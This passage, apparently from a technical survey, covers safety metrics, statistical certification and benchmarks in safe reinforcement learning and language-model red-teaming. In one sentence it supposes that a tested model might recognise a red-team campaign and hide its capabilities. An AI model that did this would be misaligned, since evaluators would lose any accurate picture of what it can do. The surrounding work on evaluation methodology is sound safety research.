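The modest gap between the last two columns comes from Boole's inequality. Dividing one by the other gives an m of about 1.1 in the first row and 1.2 in the second. (The third row is based on only about six failures.) A vehicle that hit an obstacle region usually spent only one step there, so these policies resemble B. Ono and colleagues also cite a theoretical reason to expect a small gap. If failures at different steps are independent, the gap is on the order of the square of the limit, which is tiny when the limit is small.

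Unsafe steps are poorly described as independent when a robot gets stuck in a hazard zone. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) says that a method based on Boole's inequality is conservative because it ignores correlations. A is an extreme case of correlation, since an episode with one unsafe step has 99 more. Therefore, m must be measured on a new task before the favourable numbers for path planning can be assumed to apply there.

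A limit can also be far above the true risk for reasons unrelated to Boole's inequality. In a simulated Mars landing, Ono and colleagues allowed a risk of 0.1% and got a policy whose expected number of unsafe steps was 0.00016, or 0.016%. The best landing target jumped from one site to another as the algorithm put more weight on safety, and no policy the algorithm could reach used the whole allowance. Ranking systems by the risk their designers allowed would not show this gap between allowed and actual risk.

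### Exact conversions from logs and flags

Anyone who has the total cost of each test episode does not need the inequalities. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) defines a cost that is zero when a state obeys the safety rule and positive when it does not. An episode then obeys the rule throughout exactly when its total cost is zero, so the episode totals give both the average cost and the number of violating episodes. The positive costs can also vary with the severity of the violation. Sampling error arises only when estimating the true probability of a violation from those episodes. Publishing the list of episode costs instead of their average would make many conversions unnecessary.

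A designer can make the conversion exact by changing what the cost measures before training. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) adds a flag to the state. The flag starts at 1 if the system begins in a safe state, drops to 0 at the first unsafe state, and stays there. Its average value at the end of the episode is the probability that the whole episode was safe, so one minus that average is the violation probability. The equivalent in Safety Gym is a cost of 1 for the first unsafe step and 0 for later ones. A's expected cost would then be 0.01 and B's 0.5, equal to their violation probabilities.

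Schmid and colleagues compared this method with one based on Boole's inequality, tuning both to a safety probability of 0.9. In their simulation, a vehicle moving at constant speed under random disturbances had to stay near a target point and avoid a restricted area. The policy trained with the flag averaged 7,260 on the task objective, which measures distance from the target, where lower is better. The policy based on Boole's inequality averaged 7,580.

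Part of that saving comes from behaviour that many operators would dislike. The policy based on Boole's inequality leaves the restricted area as fast as it can, because every further step there counts against it. Once the flag has dropped, further steps there no longer count against the other policy, so it continues through the area if that route has a lower cost. Schmid and colleagues themselves call such policies potentially "controversial". The conversion is exact for violation probability but ignores how long a violation lasts, so it does not suit harm that builds up over time.

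### Dividing a budget into per-step limits

Wachi and colleagues also state that a limit on expected cumulative cost is transformable into limits on the expected cost of each step. They consider per-step constraints easier to handle in both theory and practice, so the result would be valuable. Their proof uses the remaining budget, which without discounting is

bₜ = d − (c₁ + … + cₜ₋₁).

Because costs are never negative, an episode's total cost stays within d exactly when each step's cost cₜ is at most the remaining budget bₜ. Taking averages gives E[cₜ] ≤ E[bₜ] at every step, and the proof uses E[bₜ] as the threshold dₜ.

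The algebra is correct, but E[bₜ] depends on the policy, since a policy that incurs more cost early has less budget left later. The survey's per-step formulation uses thresholds fixed in advance, and the equivalence then fails. For example, in a task with two steps and a budget of 1, a robot can at each step either cross a hazard zone at a cost of 1 or go round it at no cost. Crossing only at the first step and crossing only at the second are both within budget. Thresholds that allow both policies must be at least 1 at each step, but they then also allow the robot to cross twice, at a total cost of 2, so no pair of fixed thresholds allows exactly the policies that are within budget.

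Fixed thresholds still give a one-way conversion. If they add up to no more than d, any policy that meets all of them has an expected total of at most d. However, a policy can fail them solely because of when its costs occur. Dividing Safety Gym's budget of 25 evenly over 1,000 steps allows an expected cost of 0.025 per step. If B's unsafe step always came at step 500, its expected cost at that step would be 0.5, and B would fail even though its expected total is a fiftieth of the budget. The survey's theorem that per-step limits are a conservative approximation of a joint chance constraint still holds despite the objection, because thresholds that add up to 0.05 guarantee a violation probability of at most 0.05.

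The survey applies the same conversion to constraints that hold almost surely. Their threshold is bₜ itself, which depends on what has happened so far in the episode. A controller can track this and act on it. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, describes a mechanism that computes a limit for each step from the remaining budget, the remaining horizon and information about the context, and changes any proposed action that would exceed the limit. A policy behaves differently with this mechanism than without it, so a test result for one case is not a converted result for the other.

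### Training on a cost limit in place of a probability limit

To use a cost constraint in place of a probability constraint, the designer has to choose a threshold that guarantees the required probability. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use the yes-or-no cost and require that the expected share of unsafe steps be at most ε/H. The expected number of unsafe steps, E[S], is then at most ε, so by Boole's inequality the probability of a violation is also at most ε. For ε = 0.05 and H = 1,000 steps, the policy may take one unsafe step in 20,000 on average. Safety Gym's usual threshold is 500 times as high.

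This limit rejects A because A's expected cost of 1.0 is twenty times the limit, even though its violation probability of 0.01 is well within the target. Chen and colleagues also prove that every policy with a violation probability of at most ε has an expected cost of at most εH, which is 50 here. A limit of 50 would accept A, but it would also accept B, as would any other limit that accepts A, because B's expected cost is only 0.5.

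The rejected policies may include the ones with the highest reward. Let R_P be the best reward under the probability constraint and R_C the best reward under the cost limit ε. Chen and colleagues prove that

R_C ≤ R_P ≤ R_C + λε(H − 1)/H.

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the cost constraint, the rate at which the best reward would rise if the constraint were loosened. The loss from the substitution is therefore at most about λε, which is small when the task is easy to do safely. At ε = 0 the two constraints are identical. Because λ depends on ε, the loss may not shrink in proportion to ε as the target gets stricter. The proof also assumes that the policy class can represent any policy, and a limited class adds an error term.

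In a simulated navigation task, Chen and colleagues found that training on the probability gave a higher average reward than training on the cost at the same level of safety. They also tested a simulated lunar lander that had to keep its speed below 0.9 for the whole descent, with a target of 95% safe episodes. Without a constraint, 84.3% of episodes were safe. Training on the cost raised this to 89.0%, while two versions of training on the probability reached 93.3% and 95.3%. A policy that met the limit E[S] ≤ 0.05 would have been safe in at least 95% of episodes, so the policy trained on the cost cannot have met it. The guarantee applies only to policies that meet the cost limit, and training may not find one.

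Their results on two Safety Gym tasks, one with a simple robot and one with a car, give figures for the lost reward.

| Training | Reward, simple robot | Safety, simple robot | Reward, car | Safety, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.79 | 80.6% | 17.65 | 79.9% |
| Cost constraint | 5.63 | 89.4% | 7.85 | 89.4% |
| Probability constraint | 6.76 | 94.3% | 14.62 | 99.1% |

Training on cost gave 17% less reward than training on probability for the simple robot and 46% less for the car, with lower safety in both cases. These differences cannot all be attributed to the constraint, because the two kinds of training used different learning algorithms. For the simple robot, the difference in reward of 1.13 is much smaller than the standard deviation of either result, about 6.

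In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice for a humanoid robot and a small drone. When they trained directly on the probability constraint, learning tended to stall, possibly because one safe-or-unsafe signal per episode is too sparse. They switched to a cost of 1 − ε/H for an unsafe step and −ε/H for a safe one, and required the expected total to be at most zero. The −ε/H terms add up to −ε over an episode of H steps, so without discounting this is again the requirement E[S] ≤ ε. In the version they used for training, the cost of a safe step rises smoothly towards zero as the robot approaches danger. This smooth cost is never lower than the original, so the guarantee still holds.

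Their training also used a discount factor, because it worked better in practice, and discounting weakens the guarantee. Late violations count for less in the cost but just as much in the probability. Mestres and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the discounted constraint satisfies

P(at least one violation) ≤ εκ, where κ = (1 − γᴴ) / (H(1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹).

Without discounting, κ is 1. The humanoid's episodes lasted 500 steps (10 seconds at 50 decisions per second), with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. This makes κ about 30 and the upper limit about 3, so the formula guarantees nothing. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and ε = 0.05, κ is about 2,300 and the upper limit is about 115. A discount factor of 0.9999 would have kept the drone's limit at 0.053. Dividing ε by κ in the cost function would also fix the problem, but with γ = 0.99 it would make the drone's ε about 2,300 times smaller.

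The robots did better than these limits suggest. The humanoid learned to walk with substantially fewer violating episodes than under PPO, a standard algorithm that Mestres and colleagues ran without a constraint, and it ended with a comparable reward. They acknowledge that the guarantees are loose and that the experiments do not meet some of the theory's assumptions. They had no successful policy trained on the probability itself, so their results do not measure the reward lost through the substitution. They report the share of episodes with at least one violation, so readers can compare the policies on violation probability without converting between measures.

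### Which conversions are exact

The table separates exact conversions from those that give only a limit in one direction. Costs are undiscounted unless it states otherwise.

| From | To | Type | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of each test episode | Number of violating episodes, average cost | Exact for those episodes | That an episode costs zero only if nothing unsafe happened |
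| Violation probability or expected cost | The other of the two | Exact | Average cost of a violating episode |
| Expected cost | Violation probability | Upper limit | Smallest charge for an unsafe step |
| Certified bound | Expected cost | Upper limit, at the same confidence | Horizon or longest possible violation, and largest charge per step |
| Discounted expected cost | Violation probability | Weaker upper limit | Discount factor, horizon and smallest charge |
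| Limit on time in unsafe states | Limit on expected cost | Exact | List of unsafe states |
| Limit on violation probability | Limit on expected cost, with a flag | Exact | A record in the state of any earlier violation |
| Limit on violation probability | Limit on expected cost, without a flag | One-way, stricter | A charge of at least 1 for every unsafe step |
| Limit on expected cumulative cost | Fixed limits on expected cost per step | One-way, stricter | A division of the budget among the steps |

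## How can an observed violation count be set beside a certified bound?

To convert between a violation probability and an expected cost, a tester has to know one of them, but a test only estimates it. If policy A's log shows 10 violating episodes in 1,000, its true violation probability may be somewhat above or below 0.01. Policy C comes with a certificate that its violation probability is at most 0.05, at 99% confidence. The certificate covers future episodes rather than ones already logged, so to compare the two policies, the tester has to turn policy A's count into an upper limit on its violation probability, with a confidence level.

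### The parts of a certificate

To interpret a certificate, a reader needs to know five things: the event or quantity it limits, the limit, the confidence, the source of randomness that the confidence covers, and the assumptions about the world. For C, the event is at least one unsafe step in an episode, the limit on its probability is 0.05, and the confidence is 99%. The other two depend on how the verifier produced the certificate, and a summary can easily omit them.

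If δ is 0.005, the safety theorem of Vignola and colleagues also holds at 99% confidence. However, it bounds the expected cost, and they state in an appendix that it does not guarantee that every run's cost will be below the threshold.

The 99% in this theorem is a probability over whole training runs. The algorithm builds a statistical model of how the robot moves and draws M random versions of it. It then runs only policies whose expected cost stays below a threshold, set slightly under the limit, in all M versions. The proof requires that the robot's true dynamics stay within the model's error band throughout training and that at least one of the M versions lie very close to them. Each condition fails with probability at most δ, which gives the theorem's 2δ. If both hold, every policy used in training meets the limit; otherwise, the theorem guarantees nothing about any of them. Over 100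 separate training runs, it therefore allows for about one in which policies exceed the limit, possibly for many episodes in a row.

Vignola and colleagues argue that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about the unknown dynamics. Their proof can require a large number of versions, M, but they found that far fewer were enough in practice. A robot trained with fewer versions than the proof requires may behave well, but the theorem no longer applies to it.

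Belzner and Wirsing's safety requirement specifies separately how often a policy must be safe and how confident the tester must be of that. In one of their tasks, the policy must be safe in at least 85% of episodes, with 98% confidence. More testing can raise the confidence but cannot change how often the policy is safe. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, knew of no research on how to balance the risk of a future failure against the risk that the data were misleading. The confidence level a developer chooses affects the limit it can publish. For example, 90 episodes without a violation support a violation rate of at most 0.05 at 99% confidence, or at most 0.033 at 95% confidence. Two limits should therefore be compared at the same confidence level.

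### From a count to an upper limit

The standard way to turn a count into a limit is the Clopper–Pearson method, which two statisticians published in 1934. Suppose that x of n independent episodes contain a violation. If the true violation probability were p, the chance of seeing x or fewer violating episodes would be

P(X ≤ x) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, x,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i episodes out of n. This chance falls as p rises. The upper limit at confidence 1 − β is the p at which it equals β, since a higher p would make such a low count too unlikely. A spreadsheet can find it as the 1 − β quantile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. Statisticians call the method exact because, whatever the true p, at least a share 1 − β of repeated tests would give a limit no lower than p.

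After a test with no violations, only the term for i = 0 remains, and the equation has a simple solution:

(1 − p)ⁿ = β, so p = 1 − β^(1/n).

At 95% confidence this is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. At 99% it is close to 4.6/n. Solving for n instead gives the number of clean episodes needed to support a limit ε:

n = ln β / ln(1 − ε), rounded up.

For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, n is 90, the number behind certificates like C's. For ε = 0.001 at the same confidence, n is 4,603. Weak claims need very little data. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) applies the formula to a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive the drug with an added treatment and none loses any hearing, we can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing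 loss with the treatment is below 31%.

| Test result | Upper limit at 95% | Upper limit at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 violating episodes in 90 | 0.033 | 0.050 |
| 0 in 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0046 |
| 10 in 1,000 (policy A) | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 500 in 1,000 (policy B) | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 0 in 4,603 | 0.00065 | 0.0010 |

A's violation probability is therefore at most 0.02 at 99% confidence, against 0.05 for C. This doesn't show that A is safer, because an upper limit depends on how much a policy was tested as well as how it behaves. If C's certificate came from 90 clean runs, even a perfect policy could not have received a lower limit from that test. With a violation rate of 1%, A would complete 90 episodes without a violation 40% of the time (0.99⁹⁰ = 0.40), and would then have the same certificate as C. Publishing x and n along with the limit lets readers separate the policy's behavior from the amount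 of testing.

Scholz also discusses a seemingly cautious shortcut that some people use after n clean trials: they assume the next trial would have failed and report 1/(n + 1) as the failure rate. For 90 clean episodes this gives 0.011, but we can be only about 63% confident in that figure as an upper limit.

### Choices that change the confidence

The formula assumes that the tester fixed n before the test. If a developer plans 90 episodes, sees one violation and extends the test to 130, the formula no longer applies. One violation in 130 episodes also supports a limit of 0.05 at 99% confidence, but only if the developer planned 130 from the start. With the extension, a policy whose true violation probability is 0.05 can pass at either 90 or 130. This raises its chance of passing from 1.0% to 1.6%, so the actual confidence is 98.4%.

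Belzner and Wirsing's algorithm starts by treating all violation probabilities as equally likely and updates this distribution after every episode. It stops when the distribution gives at least a 98% probability that the policy meets the requirement, or at least a 98% probability that it does not. If the requirement is that 85% of episodes be safe, a policy passes if its first 24 episodes are all safe. A policy that is safe in just under 85% of episodes has a 2% chance of such a run, and it can still pass later if the run fails. The 98% is a reasonable degree of belief given the starting assumption, but it does not limit the share of bad policies that pass to 2%, as a Clopper–Pearson test with a fixed number of episodes would.

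Picking the best of several candidates also weakens the result. If a developer tests 20 policies for 90 episodes each, and every policy has a true violation probability of 0.05, there is an 18% chance that at least one shows no violations. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this problem for prompts used to screen out attacks with a language model. Its certificate starts from a Clopper–Pearson limit on the share of attacks each prompt misses, and divides the permitted error equally among the candidates. Dividing the error this way among the 20 policies would raise the number of clean episodes each one needs from 90 to 149.

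A reader also needs to know how many inputs the stated confidence covers. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) certifies a defence on 50 harmful prompts, using a million samples and a 99% Clopper–Pearson limit for each. It explicitly does not claim 99% confidence that all 50 limits hold at once. If each limit had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error among the 50 would be about 40%. The certificates took roughly two weeks to compute on eight high-end processors, so larger samples would require a lot of computing time.

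### Sampled situations and assumed models

A test limit and a certificate can share the form "at most ε at confidence 1 − β" and still depend on different things.

| Part | Test of policy A | Theorem of Vignola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Event or quantity | At least one unsafe step in an episode | Expected cost of an episode |
| Limit | 0.02 | The threshold d |
| Confidence | 99% | 1 − 2δ |
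| What the confidence covers | The draw of 1,000 test episodes | Learning and the draw of model versions |
| Main assumptions | Independent episodes, with future ones drawn in the same way | Gaussian noise, a prior model with a known error limit, a policy that is safe under everything the prior model allows |

A's limit requires no model of how the robot moves, but it applies only to situations drawn in the same way as those in the test. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean test places no upper limit on harm in use without an assumption that links the test to use. If all the harm occurs in one kind of situation, and that kind almost never comes up in the test but almost always comes up in use, the test can be clean while the system fails nearly every time it is used. Kaur also compared two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench,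 with 9,089 real user queries. The average similarity was about 0.18 between prompts within the benchmarks and about 0.06 between benchmark prompts and user queries. The user queries came from ordinary conversations, so the comparison does not show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks.

A proof can cover situations that never came up in testing, as long as its model describes them correctly. Some certificates combine proof with sampling. In scenario optimisation, a designer draws many possible versions of the environment from a chosen distribution and finds a policy that is safe in all of them. The resulting limit applies to further draws from that distribution. Vignola and colleagues object that the real robot is one fixed system, not a draw from the distribution. If C's 0.05 were a limit of this kind, C could be unsafe in up to 5% of possible robots. The real one could be among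 them, and C could then violate the rule in every episode. Their theorem avoids this problem by treating the true dynamics as fixed, but it assumes a known limit on the prior model's error.

Testing the certified policy can reveal a false assumption. If C's limit holds for the tested episodes, a run of 1,000 should produce at most 50 violating episodes on average. Seventy or more would be strong evidence that the certificate is wrong for those episodes. A run with no violations would support a limit of 0.0046 at 99% confidence, much stricter than the certificate's, but only for the situations in the test.

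### Harms too rare to count

For some harms, such as help with a mass-casualty weapon, even one failure in 10,000 requests could be unacceptable. Kaur asks how far a clean test should change anyone's mind about such a harm, using two hypotheses. The model is either dangerous, with a harm rate of p per prompt, or acceptable, with a lower rate of rp. The usual choice in the paper is r = 0.5, so that the acceptable model fails half as often. The chance of n independent clean results is (1 − p)ⁿ if the model is dangerous and (1 − rp)ⁿ if it is acceptable. Their ratio is

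Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds that the model is dangerous equal the prior odds times Λ₀. A value near 1 means the test gave almost no evidence, and a value near 0 means it gave strong evidence that the risk is acceptable.

AdvBench has 520 prompts. For p = 0.001, a clean result gives Λ₀ = 0.77, so someone who began at even odds should still put the chance that the model is dangerous at 44%. For p = 0.01, Λ₀ is 0.073 and that chance falls to 7%. The table gives the ratios for 520 prompts with no failures and with exactly one, and the number of clean trials needed to divide the odds by 100.

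| Dangerous rate p | Chance that a dangerous model has a clean test | Ratio, clean test | Ratio, one failure | Clean trials for a ratio of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.073 | 0.15 | 915 |
| 0.001 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 9,204 |
| 0.0001 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 92,097 |
| 0.00001 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 1.99 | 921,028 |

The 9,204 trials for p = 0.001 are about twice the 4,603 that the Clopper–Pearson method requires for a limit of 0.001 at 99% confidence. Kaur's calculation needs more trials because its acceptable model also fails sometimes, so a trial without a failure is weaker evidence for one hypothesis over the other. If the acceptable model never failed (r = 0), both calculations would give 4,603.

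Every testing budget has a harm rate below which even a clean result is too weak. For small p, ln Λ₀ is close to −np(1 − r). If the tester can afford at most N trials and wants a ratio of τ or lower, the boundary is

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the boundary is about 0.000014, or one failure in 72,000 prompts. Below that rate, 100,000 trials without a failure cannot halve the odds that the model is dangerous. Halving the odds is a modest standard, and Kaur derives stricter ones from how bad each kind of error is. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay and the initial odds are even, τ should be 0.01, which raises the boundary to about 0.00009, or one in 11,000.

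Kaur does not claim that the rate of any particular harm is below the boundary, since nobody has measured these rates well. The budget is also an assumption. A million trials would lower the boundary tenfold, and may be feasible where software can judge the answers, so the argument is strongest for harms that need expert judges.

Comparing two models takes more data than certifying one. A model with a 1% harm rate has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a harmful response. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved this rate, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance of detecting the improvement is 22.6%. A developer could have good evidence that two models each have a harm rate below 1% but very little evidence about which is safer.

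### One failure against a clean sheet

The ratio for exactly one failure in n trials is

Λ₁ = (1/r) · [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹.

The factor 1/r appears because the dangerous model is 1/r times as likely to fail on any given prompt. At p = 0.001 and n = 520, one failure multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54, while a clean sheet multiplies them by 0.77. The failure is the stronger evidence. The two results carry equal weight at

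p ≈ ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)),

which is 0.00133 for 520 prompts and r = 0.5. Below that rate, one failure outweighs a clean sheet, and the gap widens as the harm gets rarer. At p = 0.00001, the clean sheet hardly moves the odds, while the failure nearly doubles them.

When the dangerous model's failure rate is above 0.00133, a clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure, which Kaur emphasises as a point in favour of benchmarks. At a rate of 1%, it is 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale. But at that rate both results are evidence of safety. In 520 prompts, the dangerous model would fail about five times and the acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure is fewer than expected from either and favours the acceptable model. A single failure is evidence of danger only when the rate is below about 0.0027, so a clean test outweighs such evidence only in the narrow range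 between 0.00133 and about 0.0027.

The comparison also concerns only how often the model fails, not whether it can produce a dangerous output at all. One reproduced failure is almost conclusive evidence that it can, but finding no failures in a test of any feasible size is almost no evidence that it can't.

### Ways past the sample-size limit

The sample sizes above assume prompts that the tester chose in advance. Skilled attackers can get more evidence from each trial. In Kaur's invented example, a red-team campaign (an organised attempt to make a model misbehave) succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to match that at p = 0.001. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns give a ratio of only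 0.13, which is weaker evidence than the single failure in the first case. A tester therefore needs both success rates. Measuring the rate for dangerous models requires a reference model that is known to be dangerous, and the measured rate will be too high for the model under test if that model recognises the campaign and hides what it can do.

Another approach is to make failures artificially common and estimate the real failure rate from the raised one. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to compare secret tokens without leaking them. Two thousand runs typically produce no failures before or after this training. That supports an upper limit of 0.0015 on the failure rate at 95% confidence in both cases, but does not show whether the training helped. It took a few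 hundred thousand runs to find out by direct counting.

The method amplifies failures by reversing the change that training made to the probability of each next token, then continuing in the same direction past the original model until failures are frequent. In the example, 124 of 1,024 amplified runs failed. The method uses the token probabilities in those failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate changes with amplification, then extrapolates to the trained model. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, the method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000.

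Kaur writes that a method whose required effort grows more slowly than 1/p would move the boundary, and this method appears to do so for the failures tested. But it needs the full token probabilities of both models, and it assumes that the trend in the amplified runs continues down to the real rate. Its estimates were sometimes wrong by more than a factor of three, so they cannot replace an upper limit that has a stated confidence level.

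### When trials are not independent

All the sample sizes above are for independent trials. Suppose that C's 90 clean episodes used only nine obstacle layouts, ten times each, and that C always behaves the same way on a given layout. The test then contains only nine independent trials, and the upper limit at 99% confidence rises from 0.05 to 0.40.

Real cases usually fall between full independence and exact repetition. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. Survey statisticians describe the loss of information with the design effect,

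D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Dividing n by D gives the effective sample size. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones. With 25 per family, they are worth about 153. Kaur treats these figures as approximations and advises against putting them into the Clopper–Pearson formula. A beta-binomial model, which represents the correlation directly, is a better basis for the limit. In either case, correlation makes a clean test more likely at any given failure rate, so the ordinary limit is too optimistic.

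There is evidence that failures do cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) tested three small language models on mathematics problems built from templates and found that their failures followed systematic patterns. In a red-team campaign, each attempt builds on the last, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if the same expert makes a hundred attempts.

A tester can avoid correlation between prompts by studying one prompt at a time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson method to repeated answers to a single fixed prompt. The resulting limit applies only to that prompt and the test settings. In the paper's example, the model gave no harmful answers at a temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) of 0.7 and four at 1.0. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds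 on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) cautions that even repeated answers may not be fully independent, and that unsafe answers may be as rare as one in a million. Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is no higher than that would take about 4.6 million samples with no unsafe answers.

Nazeri and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the chance of harm that needs neither independent trials nor a confidence level. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Their algorithm searches for harmful answers and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The true chance of harm cannot be lower than this sum if the evaluator judged the answers correctly. However, a low sum may only mean that the search missed most of the harmful answers.

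It is not always clear from published results what counts as a trial. Kaur discusses Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts. This gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce harm. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and a user's risk depends on the share of answers that are harmful. If one harmful answer was enough to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 answers could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

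## How do safe reinforcement learning benchmarks put different methods on one scale?

Policy A's test and the theorem of Vignola and colleagues limit different quantities, so comparing them requires a conversion. Benchmark designers avoid this step by setting aside each method's claimed guarantee. They run every policy in the same simulated environments, apply the same cost function and compare the average costs. Policy C would get an average cost from its own episodes, just as A and B would. In metrology's terms, the benchmark procedure becomes the reference, and the score is a method-defined measurand, meaning a quantity defined by the procedure used to measure it.

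### Safety Gym's three measures

Safety Gym set the pattern in 2019. Its 18 environments with unsafe elements combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of hazards. In PointGoal1, a small robot that can turn and drive forwards or backwards has to reach a circle marked on the floor. It earns reward for getting closer and a bonus for arriving, and then the circle moves. The floor also has hazard zones. They don't block the robot, so the quickest route may lead through them, but each step inside them adds 1 to the episode's cost. PointGoal1 also contains a vase, but hitting vases adds to the cost only in PointGoal2.

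Besides the average episode cost and the cost rate, Ray and colleagues record the average return (total reward) of an episode. Any agent whose average cost is above the limit ranks below every agent that meets the limit. If two agents meet the limit after equally long training, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. If each agent is better on one measure, the rule does not rank them. A and B both meet the limit of 25, so the difference between their average costs would not affect their ranking.

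To summarise many environments in one figure, Ray and colleagues compare each agent with PPO trained without any constraint. They divide return and cost rate by PPO's values. For the final cost J, they use only the part above the limit:

normalised violation = max(0, J − 25) / (J of PPO − 25).

A score of 0 means the agent met the limit, and a score of 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. (A small constant replaces the denominator if PPO meets the limit.) The table gives averages over all 18 environments, with three training runs in each.

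| Algorithm | Violation | Cost rate | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.132 | 1.004 | 1.094 |
| CPO | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.784 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.24 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.331 |

TRPO is another standard learning algorithm. The Lagrangian versions penalize cost, and the penalty grows while the average cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. CPO, or Constrained Policy Optimization, instead works out at each update which policy changes should keep the average cost within the limit.

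The results show why researchers wanted a common test, since ranking CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian by their theoretical claims would have put them in the wrong order for Safety Gym's tasks. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) notes that CPO's theory limits the worst-case violation, while TRPO-Lagrangian has no theoretical guarantee of meeting the constraint. In Safety Gym, however, CPO's excess cost was 59% of PPO's, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was only 2%. Ray and colleagues infer that approximation errors stopped CPO from meeting the limit.

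However, the test measures one implementation of each method, so CPO's result of 0.593 is weak evidence about CPO as a method. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) complain that earlier implementations, including Safety Gym's CPO, performed badly, and that many papers reported poor results because they reused that code. They say their own versions, with suitable settings, are safer on most tasks. Ray and colleagues had themselves warned that their hand-tuned settings did not show the best each algorithm could do.

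The return column helps identify methods that have few violations because they failed to learn the task. A robot that never learns to walk towards the goal, for example, seldom enters a hazard zone. On the six environments with Doggo, a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation score of only 0.021, but its return was 0.0.

### Shared simulators and shared code

Safety Gym depended on a software package that received no updates after 2021. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt it on current software and added robots, tasks, camera input and multi-agent environments. They also released a library of 16 algorithms and analysed them in 54 environments. OmniSafe, a software framework from an overlapping team, also provides shared implementations of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, so researchers can compare two methods without writing both themselves.

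Results from a rebuilt benchmark aren't directly comparable with results from the original. Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical models of two of the original robots, Point and Car, because the robots oscillated too much. This probably made the robots more realistic, but a cost of 25 in the old PointGoal1 and a cost of 25 in the new one now come from different procedures. A researcher who wants to compare a 2019 algorithm with a new one has to run the old algorithm again on the new version.

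GUARD does the most to keep experimental conditions the same across methods. Zhao and colleagues were concerned that set-ups differed widely between papers, so they gave all their safe learning methods the same underlying algorithm (TRPO), neural network size and training procedure. A difference in score should therefore come from the safety component. Some of these methods limit the average cost of an episode, while others add a safety layer, which checks each proposed action and replaces it with a nearby one that it predicts to be safe.

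The drawback is that GUARD may not test a method in the form its inventors recommend. If a safety layer works well with another learning algorithm, GUARD's results won't show it. GUARD also leaves out methods that rely on a model of the environment, because they need more assumptions. This excludes many of the methods with the strongest proofs.

### Cost as a share of the limit

In all of these benchmarks, agents learn by acting in a simulator, whereas offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded episodes, which suits tasks where trial and error would be dangerous. Liu and colleagues built DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) for this setting, with more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 tasks. Of these, 21 come from Safety-Gymnasium, eight from Bullet-Safety-Gym (a similar suite with shorter episodes), and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive, where collisions and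 leaving the road incur costs. The trained policies then run in the simulators.

DSRL's safety score is the normalised cost,

normalised cost = average episode cost / limit,

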